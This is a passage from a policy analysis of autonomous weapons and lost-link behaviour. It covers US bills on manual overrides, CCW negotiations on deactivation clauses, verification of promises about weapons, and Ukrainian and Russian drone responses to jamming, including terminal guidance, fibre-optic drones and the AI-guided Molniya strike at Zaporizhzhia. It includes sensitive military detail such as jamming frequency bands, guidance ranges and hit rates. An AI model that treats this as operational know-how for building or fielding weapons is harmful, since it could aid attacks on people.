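Two other Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), would tie human control to how well the machine performs. In their summary of the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, they call for the Pentagon to use AI as fully as practicable. Operators would have to be able to monitor any deployed AI-enabled system, notice unintended behaviour and shut the system down by hand. The requirement for a manual override would last until the AI reached a reliability threshold "comparable to manned systems".

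The summary does not mention lost contact, and a remote override needs a working link. If operators must always be able to shut a weapon down, the Pentagon could not send it anywhere an enemy might jam it, unless it stopped by itself when it lost contact. If the override has to work only while the link does, the requirement would not restrict a weapon that has lost contact. Armed forces could probably accept the second version, but the first would be stricter than the HALO Act because it might also bar attacks on targets an operator had already picked.

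The reliability threshold also has a weakness, because drones that share a software flaw can match people's average error rate and still make nearly all their wrong attacks in one period. An override is most valuable during that period, but under this bill the Pentagon could already have removed it. A better threshold would limit errors in the worst periods as well as on average, and would require testing the weapons with their links jammed.

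Coons and Reed's bill would also make the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, responsible for reviewing weapons before development and fielding, with a legal review by the Pentagon's general counsel. The bill would put the review into law, but fewer officials could refuse approval, because the directive currently requires three to agree at each stage.

Arms Control Today reported that a Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The rules will become binding only if both houses agree on a text that includes them and the president signs it. If the final law requires a "fail-safe", Congress will need to define the term, because it has two opposite meanings.

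### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress considers limits, the Pentagon is reorganising itself to field more of these weapons. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). According to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

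A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. That gives legislators some leverage over how its weapons behave, though perhaps not much, because according to the memo Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The memo describes the command's mission as building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and adapting them.

The directive was not written with such a command in mind. It makes the armed services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons, reviewing their legality and submitting them for approval. Other combatant commanders mainly have to use weapons as approved, and they need specific approval to modify one to operate outside the exempt categories. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If these include buying weapons and rewriting their software,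 the Pentagon will have to decide whether the command must seek approval before it changes what a drone does when jammed. A review by three senior officials is unlikely to keep up with software updates as frequent as Ukraine's.

A single headquarters could also make a stop rule easier to introduce by setting the same lost-link behaviour for every service and testing it once, though nothing in its published mission suggests that it will.

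### Approvals that outsiders cannot see

The Pentagon does not disclose how it applies the directive. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had undergone or would undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon was still sharing little information in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

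This secrecy hides the most important evidence, which is what officials decided about particular weapons. They might have approved a drone on condition that it return home when jammed, or one that keeps choosing targets until its battery dies, and either decision would be consistent with the published directive. They might also have approved nothing, or rejected a weapon because of how it behaved without a link. A condition that made an approved weapon stop when it lost contact would be better evidence than the 2012 sentence that the armed forces accept such rules, because they would have given up something they wanted.

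Going by the published texts, the Pentagon accepted a rule against choosing new targets after losing contact, but for weapons that were not supposed to choose targets anyway, and it probably kept a way to approve exceptions. It has been more consistent about limits on time and, since 2023, on area, which its own commanders set. Neither version of the directive required an approved autonomous weapon to stop merely because it had lost contact. Pentagon officials can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so a stop rule accepted this year might not last until the next annual review.

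## What other governments have agreed to

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have accepted several non-binding texts, most of which mention deactivating a weapon or limiting where and for how long it may attack. None specifies what a weapon should do when its data link fails, so we have to infer how each clause would apply to a weapon that has lost contact.

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

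### The draft's clauses on stopping

*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December 2025, lists measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control. States would limit a weapon's "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" and keep it within "a defined perimeter". They would prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. They would also ensure that it can be deactivated "in a timely manner", has a mechanism for "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization", or both.

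The operator of the radar-hunting munition can deactivate it until minute 12. After that, only a built-in mechanism can, and the draft's "and/or" means that such a mechanism is enough. The draft does not specify what must trigger it. A detector of lost signals would qualify, but so would a timer set for minute 38. A battery that runs out might also qualify, because the CCW's protocol on mines defines self-deactivation as the exhaustion of an essential component such as a battery. The clause is therefore closer to a preset limit than to a stop rule.

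The clause on mission parameters would do more to restrict a weapon that has lost contact, because it would stop the weapon from widening its own operating area or adding types of target. However, a commander could probably still load a back-up mode before launch that let the weapon attack more types of target when jammed, since the weapon would then be following its parameters. Turkey gave a similar reading on 4 September 2026, when it said it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised earlier, according to a United Nations transcript.

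### Who resisted them

The experts argued over revised versions of these clauses on 1 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, automatic transcript, shows who resisted them.

The United States objected to "in a timely manner", because the law of war does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. It proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for. Under that wording, the munition could hunt radars until its battery died. The US delegate treated assessing a weapon's likely effects and limiting civilian harm as always necessary, but called deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation "at times not feasible". Jamming is an obvious obstacle, though the delegate did not mention it.

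China wanted to delete the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only the limit on types of target. The group had gone further in 2023, when it concluded that states should also limit duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. China also proposed that developers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". Its delegate explained that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when disconnected. If the interpretation and the automatic transcript are both accurate, a major military power has told the UN that weapons with something like a stop rule exist. This does not show that China requires them to stop, because a small drone may shut down only because it can do nothing useful without its operator.

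Israel wanted the measures to apply only "where appropriate". It also proposed letting a weapon change its own mission parameters as long as the change did not violate the law of war. This proposal would matter more than any of the others for a weapon out of contact, because the weapon could leave its assigned area or choose other kinds of target by itself.

Some close US allies also resisted firm duties. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as obligations. Ukraine supported keeping the list, and said the list had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. Since Ukraine's forces fight under heavy jamming, its support suggests that an army can accept such limits. But Ukraine may also have thought that a text without legal force would restrict it little.

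The chair's revision dropped the limit on the number of engagements, which Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted back. Norway argued that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of attacks was a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intent. This limit suits a weapon that is out of contact because its software can count attacks without a communications link or knowing its position. In the earlier example, 200 drones made 300 attacks in 3 hours without contact. A cap of one attack each would hold the total to 200, preventing at least 100 wrong attacks if a shared flaw made every attack wrong.

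### September's report and November's decision

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair described the report as including a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures for exercising them. The United States, Russia, China and Israel could each have blocked the report but did not. That is some evidence of what they can accept, but they were agreeing to elements for later discussion, and several of them had insisted that the measures were only options.

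Human Rights Watch complains in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. The final version omits references to design and development, when a weapon's makers decide most of how it will behave if it loses contact. According to a United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka had objected to the words "as feasible" in the draft of 3 September. It feared that they could give legal cover to unmonitored attacks, on the grounds that monitoring was not feasible in intense fighting.

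The group went further than the Pentagon on one point. The chair put on record that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A drone that can pick its own targets when jammed therefore counts as autonomous, even if its operator normally picks every target. Under the 2023 US directive, whether it counts depends on whether anyone intended it to have such a mode.

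In November the treaty's review conference agreed to further talks aimed at regulating these weapons by 2028. About 100 states backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

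Many governments want to go faster. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties to the treaty, a majority, in favour of negotiations. A year earlier, 39 parties supported Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which favoured negotiating from the draft. They included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, Britain, India, Israel, Turkey or Ukraine. Support for a binding rule is therefore weakest among the states whose forces it would affect most.

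### A weapon that nobody would want

China has its own test for weapons that cannot be stopped. In a position paper of 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- They carry a lethal payload.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate the device once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
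- It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it would ban.

A weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable. The radar-hunting munition does not have them all, because its operator can call it off until minute 12. If it had no radio, nobody could terminate it at any stage, but the ban would still not cover it, because it would attack only listed radars and would not learn. The ban would not cover the Harpy for the same reasons. Few commanders would want a weapon that killed regardless of its target and developed in ways they did not expect, so China could ban such weapons without giving up any it was likely to use.

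China's 2022 paper also said that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. China's request in September for deactivation "as needed" suggests that it does not mean "at any time" literally. If it did, most autonomous weapons that might lose contact would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the paper's definitions, because nobody can suspend a weapon they cannot reach.

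### Declarations and national policies

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia or China. The endorsing states agree that states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

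The clause applies only when a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Losing contact does not in itself count as unintended behaviour, so the clause does not require a weapon to stop when its link fails. If the weapon does behave in unintended ways after losing contact, its operators may have no way of knowing. The declaration has no legal force, and it is unclear how much weight the Trump administration gives it.

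NATO adopted a nearly identical clause in its 2021 AI strategy. Both clauses closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, so the allies have mostly agreed to American wording. NATO also addresses lost contact directly in STANAG 4671, its airworthiness standard for larger unmanned aircraft, which requires a plan for losing the command link. But the standard concerns whether the aircraft can fly and come down safely, and does not settle whether it may attack after the link is lost.

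Britain's 2022 policy on military AI accepts that real-time human supervision can sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship has to defend itself against hypersonic weapons. Russia thinks each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, and told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. An earlier Russian working paper listed prompt deactivation and limits on targets, duration and area among the possible means of control. Russia seems to accept these tools but not a duty to use them. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published a rule on what its weapons must do when jammed.

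### Deactivating what nobody can reach

During the September talks, Ireland proposed requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defences that have only seconds to respond. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which people cannot abort the attack, but added that an autonomous weapon's own software still can.

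Norway defended the Irish idea but read it more narrowly. People would have to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law required one, but they would not need constant control. Even this would seriously restrict a jammed weapon. If a ceasefire began at minute 15, the munition's commander could not call off its attacks, and Finland's onboard abort would not help because the munition cannot detect a ceasefire.

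Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who studies the square and sets a sensible time limit has taken care, but no longer has the capacity to change anything after minute 12. Governments that resist the Irish wording mostly want care alone to be enough.

A state can honestly promise that its weapon will deactivate itself by a certain time. If the weapon keeps choosing targets without a link, the state can't also promise that people will be able to deactivate it at any time. A rule that makes the weapon stop choosing targets when it loses the link would let the state almost keep that second promise, because either the operator could reach the weapon or it would already have stopped. The exceptions are the seconds before the software detects that the link has failed, and cases where it never detects that the link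 is spoofed.

### What another state could check

The December draft includes very little on checking compliance. It encourages states to share voluntarily how they conduct legal reviews, with allowances for national security and commercial secrecy. Britain values this as a way to build international confidence, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States said on 3 September that it could not accept a clause on reviewing modified weapons. During such a review, an official might notice that an update had changed what a drone does when it loses contact. Turkey recorded its view that nothing in the final report requires states to share source code.

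The final report also omits traceability. Britain had explained this term as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, which is much of what an investigator would need after a disputed attack.

Some promises are easier to check than others:

| Promise about the weapon | Can it be kept without contact? | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| It flies for no more than 40 minutes | Yes | The battery of a captured weapon |
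| It stops attacking at minute 38 | Yes, with a clock | A demonstration, but only of the software loaded that day |
| It stays inside its square | Only while its position estimate is good | Where it struck, if the owner discloses the square |
| It attacks only once | Yes | Whether it is built to survive its first attack |
| It picks no new targets after losing contact | Yes | How it behaves when jammed, but not when it picked its target |
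| People can deactivate it at any time | No | Whether it has a receiver, but not whether a signal will get through |

Promises that depend on hardware are the easiest to check. Suppose a tenth of a large stock of drones lacked a promised mechanical self-destruct device. If inspectors picked 30 drones at random, they would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one without the device. The result would stay useful for some time, because removing parts from thousands of drones is slow. If the promise concerned software, the owner could load different software onto the whole stock within hours of all 30 drones passing inspection.

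In wartime, an enemy that jams a drone also tests whether the drone stops when it loses contact. But the enemy cannot easily tell a drone that obeys a stop rule from one that fails without its operator, as most still do. It also learns little if a jammed drone flies on and hits a lorry, because the drone may have chosen the lorry itself or may have been finishing an attack that its operator ordered ten seconds before the jamming began. A rule against new targets would forbid the first and allow the second, but the two look the same from the ground.

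Sealed records might help after a disputed attack. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a scheme in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. A state would keep a record of each attack and hand over only a hash, a short code computed from the record that would change if anyone altered it. If another state complained, the first state could release that one record, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm it was the original.

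This would work poorly for a loitering munition that is out of contact, because it destroys its record when it strikes and cannot send a copy first. The owner would still have the file of limits that the commander loaded before launch. An investigator could learn from that file what the munition was allowed to do, but not what it did after minute 12.

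## What armies did when their drones were jammed

Most small drones in the war in Ukraine stop when they lose contact, though nobody designed them to. Both armies have spent years trying to change this. The alternatives they chose are probably better evidence of what armed forces will accept than the texts their diplomats negotiated, because units that chose badly lost drones and missed targets.

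The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into its target. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on 38 anonymous interviews and reports that Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, so even a small rise in the share that reach a target would help them considerably.

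### How many drones jamming takes

Neither Russia's army nor Ukraine's appears to publish a count of the drones it loses to jamming. Official totals usually measure something else, such as enemy drones shot down. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026, the highest monthly total it has reported, but this is one side's claim and not a count of drones that lost contact.

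Pilots' estimates come closer. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators told CSIS that most FPV missions have only a 10–15% chance of success, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%. Jamming does not cause all of the failures. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, which is enough to miss a moving lorry. Hills and buildings cut the link, and tired pilots make mistakes. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that some of the jamming comes from the pilots' own side.

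Losses also vary with place and month, so a single national figure for jamming losses would not show most of the variation. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200–300 metres, and they use larger transmitters to jam wider areas. Pilots respond by changing frequency. In 2023 they mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they had spread out between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers along the front could not cover the whole range.

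### Finishing what the pilot started

With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone by hand until the target is in view, and software steers it the rest of the way. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving lorry and flipped a switch, and the software took over. The module costs $50–100. Such software could once recognise a target from only about 300 metres away, but Bondar says the range in combat now averages 1 km and can reach 2 km in the best conditions.

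A drone that locks on from 1 km away is still well outside a 300-metre jamming radius. At 60 km/h, it hits the target about a minute after the pilot chose it, and it spends the last 18 seconds inside the jammed area. By contrast, the munition in the earlier example could fly on for 28 minutes after its operator last saw the square.

Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated these figures when the study came out. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but the figures do not come from a trial, and companies that make such drones have a reason to rate these drones highly.

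The arithmetic is also a little loose. Bondar calls the improvement three- to fourfold, which fits only if the starting rate is near 20%. The midpoints of the two ranges, 15% and 75%, would make it fivefold. She also reports that units often need one or two drones per target where they used to need eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form, because a hit rate of 12% means about eight drones per hit (1 ÷ 0.12) and a rate of 75% means about 1.3. A success also need not be a precise hit, since the drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

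A more cautious comparison is between the guided drones and skilled pilots, since units may well give new equipment to their best crews. At the middle of each range, the success rate then rises from 40% to 75%, or 35 more successful missions in every 100. This increase is perhaps the study's closest figure for jamming losses, but it is a poor one. The software also overcomes signal delay and hills, which makes the figure too high. But lock-on does nothing for a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target, so the figure also leaves out some jamming losses.

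The module would be worth buying even if it raised the hit rate to far less than the claimed 70–80%. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 (an invented price) and hits 12% of the time. Each hit then costs $500 ÷ 0.12, or about $4,170. Adding a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate to 14.4%. For a skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time, the rate has to reach 48%.

Later figures are no better supported. A blog, spenderaedsystems (2026), gives a direct-hit rate above 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. The hit rate matches Bondar's range, but it appears to come from the manufacturer. The blog also reports that another supplier, NORDA Dynamics, delivered over 50,000 guidance modules.

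Use of AI-enhanced drones appears to have grown quickly from a low base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Even 50,000 NORDA modules would equip only about 1% of the FPV drones made in 2025, although other companies also make them. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, described growing use of drones that can complete a mission after jamming cuts off their operator (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

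Jamming does little against a drone that no longer needs its link, so decoys are an obvious response. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi discusses why jamming may be losing its effect and what dummy targets can achieve. Bondar lists inflatable tanks and false gun positions among the main problems for target-recognition software, although she also says AI can identify some of them as fake. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its disguises.

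### Flying on without a link

Long-range drones have to cross jammed areas well before they reach a target. Bondar describes a strip of jammers 60 km wide along the Russian border. Ukrainian drones get through by following a planned route, often with more than 1,000 waypoints, and comparing the ground below with stored images. People choose the target in advance. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and the flight minute by minute. A person still mainly handles the final approach, though Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the link between that person and the drone works at that distance.

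A Ukrainian defence adviser has warned that Russia's Geran drones can now also steer by stored pictures of the terrain, so they depend less on satellite signals (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). A drone can steer this way without choosing what to attack.

A rule that made these drones turn back when they first lost contact would stop many of them at the border, while a rule that only barred them from taking new targets would let them continue.

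### A cable instead of a radio

The other main answer to jamming is the fibre-optic drone, which keeps the pilot in control through a hair-thin glass cable that unwinds behind it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, first documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024. Ukrainians copied them within a week, according to Molloy.

Fibre-optic cable was at first too expensive for drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, a 20 km spool would have cost $40,000, more than a long-range Shahed, which Molloy prices at $35,000. During 2024 and 2025, production of fibre for drones grew from almost nothing. By January 2026 the drones typically reached 15–25 km, and later reports describe ranges of 40–50 km and Russian efforts to reach 65 km.

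By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). Other parts of Ukraine's forces may use fewer. Still, this is a very large change for an organisation that could have bought cheap guidance modules instead.

Hit rates for drones with and without cable are harder to find than hit rates for terminal guidance, so the best evidence that cable works is that units keep choosing it. Jammers could not stop the cable drones that Russian forces used to attack Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, says that by adapting FPV drones and loitering munitions, Russia has had limited success at battlefield air interdiction, meaning air attacks on the supplies and reinforcements behind a front line.

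Cable also lets a pilot fly a drone down a stairwell or into a tunnel, where a radio signal would fade. A crew can land one beside a road, watch through its camera and launch it again when a vehicle appears. A person is then waiting for hours for a target that may never come, a job people often suggest for autonomous weapons.

Besides costing money, the spool of fibre takes up weight that could have gone to explosives and makes the drone less agile. In the woods around Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Near Pokrovsk, so much discarded fibre covers the ground that it wraps around the running gear of vehicles and stops them.

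In the earlier model of jamming, a cable preserves the full value of a supervised attack and the jammer gains nothing, but the army must supply the spool and accept a smaller payload. Within the cable's reach, an army can therefore keep a person in control without rewarding the enemy for jamming.

Ukraine has also invested in longer-range control links for its interceptors, the small drones it flies into attacking ones. The first confirmed interception by a remotely operated drone came on the night of 24 March 2026. The following month the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine was expanding the technology so that operators could work from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. One aim is to keep operators out of danger, so the investment does not reflect only a preference for human control. One of Molloy's interviewees said all the producers were also working on fully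 autonomous interceptors, "but they are not there yet".

### The computer from Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target in this war is the Russian attack that killed three civilians at Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz also uses as an example. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that three days before the attack Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described another Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

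The fullest account is Kramer's August report in the New York Times, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. According to Meduza's (2026) summary, they found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Some of the drones had not exploded, and the data on their computers was unencrypted. Investigators could therefore see pictures the drones had taken on the way and work out from the code what the drones had been trained to attack, including propane tanks, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

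The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot steered the drone by radio. The Nvidia chip in its computer is weaker evidence by itself, because the same chip could match the ground to a map or pick out a tank. Bondar told the newspaper that the chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI, while Nvidia answered that they have many uses and are easy to buy from resellers. The code is stronger evidence than the chip, because a drone that only had to fly to a set of coordinates would not need to recognise propane tanks. The investigators work for one side in the war, but the newspaper photographed the drone and its computer.

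The drone's own decision was quite narrow. According to The Insider, its operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, and the software selected a target only in the final stretch. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the tanks at one petrol station might count as a "specific target group" that a person had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. On the stricter reading, its users chose a place and a type of object, and the software chose the object. Neither reading requires calling the drone "fully autonomous", as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) does in its headline.

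Even on the stricter reading, the drone seems closer to a weapon with preset limits than to one that decides where to fight. Those limits did not protect the people near the petrol station. A short time limit would not have protected them either, because the drone was searching the intended area, at the intended time, for what its users had specified.

### Tests and makers' claims

Evidence for other drones that choose targets is thinner. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test about two years earlier. The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. That order was much broader than the Molniya's and would apparently have covered anyone in the area, including a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. But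 the account depends on the manufacturer and describes a single test.

Some companies sell or promise something more limited. ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm, told CSIS that its software could operate without communication by loading a mission to find and destroy targets "within a specified zone". That is close to the munition with preset limits in the earlier example. The firm lists tanks, artillery, infantry and civilian cars among the things the software can recognise, though a drone would also need to recognise cars to avoid attacking them. Bondar describes full autonomy as ZIR's goal, so this is the maker's account of what its product can do, not a record of an attack. According to the spenderaedsystems blog, the HX-2, a German drone made by Helsing, can also search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection. "Re-identify" could just mean finding a target again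 after a person has picked it.

People who work with these drones tend to describe them more modestly. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Jack told Euromaidan Press that current drones have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand to the target. Both accounts are consistent with software usually taking over late, after a person has decided what to attack, though neither rules out a few exceptions.

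### The stop that nobody had to remove

There appears to be no public report of a Ukrainian or Russian unit removing a stop function from a drone, or insisting on keeping one. This may be partly because most FPV drones never had a stop function. They stopped when jammed because they could not do anything else, so a unit that added a guidance module is unlikely to have described it as removing a safety feature.

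The closest evidence concerns the VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems. If the pilot sees the signal weakening, they can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Bondar calls this a "fail-safe" because the drone does not crash when it loses the signal.

The pilot, not the cruise control, still chooses the target. Once the drone is through the jamming, the pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The pilot can make small corrections during the dive if the link still works. If it doesn't, the drone finishes the attack on its own. A rule that barred drones only from choosing new targets would allow all of this.

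The VGI-9 has one built-in restriction. A pilot must enter a PIN before each mission to activate targeting, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it. Units accept the small delay because the PIN protects them, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept a restriction that mainly protected someone else.

The price of a drone affects how willing an army would be to make it abandon an attack. If a one-way FPV drone abandons its attack, its owner loses the whole drone and gains nothing. But bringing home a $20,000 heavy multirotor, which can make several trips in a night, saves most of that money. The Fourth Law is developing a system that releases a bomb automatically and then hands control back to the pilot, who flies the drone home. A rule requiring reusable drones to return when they lose contact might therefore cost fairly little, provided that they could find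 their way.

### What the armies paid for

The responses differ in who picks the target, and so in which rules they would break.

| Response to jamming | Who picks the target | Under a rule requiring control until impact | Under a rule barring only new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The pilot, who can still break off | Allowed while the cable holds | Allowed |
| Cruise control through the jammed area | The pilot, after the link returns | Barred if control must be continuous | Allowed |
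| Terminal guidance | The pilot, before the link fails | Barred once the link fails | Allowed |
| Long-range drone on a planned route | Planners, before launch | Barred without a link | Allowed |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Software, at a place people chose | Barred | Probably barred, unless the tanks count as a selected group |

The use of terminal guidance is strong evidence that armed forces would not accept a rule requiring control until impact. Units buy it so that a jammed drone can finish its attack, and because a module costs only $50–100, they have little reason to go without it. If a government asked them to give it up, they would go back to losing most of their drones.

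The cable drones are evidence for the opposite conclusion, since the National Guard accepted heavier drones with less room for explosives to keep its pilots connected. Neither the cable drones nor the lock-on modules are an argument against a rule that only bars attacks on new targets after contact is lost. A unit that used only these two technologies could obey the sentence on lost contact in the Pentagon's 2012 directive without changing how it fights.

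The unit might still reject the rule. It may leave the choice of target to pilots only because they are still better at it. Bondar mainly attributed the absence of full autonomy in early 2025 to inadequate technology, particularly AI. She also found that Ukrainian forces wanted more autonomy wherever it made them more effective, while leaving decisions to attack to people. Valle's article describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily, which suggests a firmer preference for human choice. That preference could weaken as the software improves if Bondar is right, but it may last longer if Valle is.

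Russia's Molniya supports Bondar's explanation. Its engineers left out the antenna once they thought a computer could find a propane tank. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. The purchases so far do not show that happening on a large scale, but they were made when the alternative was poor.

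Besides jamming, those incentives include a shortage of people. Ukraine has too few, and a cable drone needs a pilot for the whole flight. Terminal guidance makes the job easier, and training on the autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and a day. A drone that found its own targets would need less of people's time, whether or not the enemy was jamming. An army could therefore give up its cables in order to need fewer pilots, and it would then lose much more by accepting a rule about lost contact than it would now.

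## Older weapons with built-in stops

Most of Ukraine's jammed drones stop because they cannot continue. A better test of what armed forces will accept is a weapon that could continue but has a device fitted by its owner to disable it. Governments agreed to such devices for sea mines and torpedoes in 1907 and for scattered landmines in 1996, and the United States began putting coded locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Armed forces also resisted these devices on other weapons, in the nuclear case largely because they expected to lose contact.

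### An hour after control ends

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines off the Chinese coast. Many broke loose and went on sinking fishing boats and coastal steamers after the war. China told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that the mines had killed more than 500 of its civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which covers mines that explode when a ship touches them.

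Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, requires built-in stops in three kinds of weapon. Unanchored mines must become harmless no more than an hour after the person who laid them loses control, moored mines as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target.

The rule on unanchored mines is perhaps the closest any treaty has come to a rule about lost contact, because its time limit starts when a person loses control of the weapon. The one-hour limit is generous. The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example would comply without any changes, since it loses its link at minute 12 and runs out of battery at minute 40. The hour suited ships under pursuit, which could drop mines behind them and needed the mines to stay live until the pursuer arrived.

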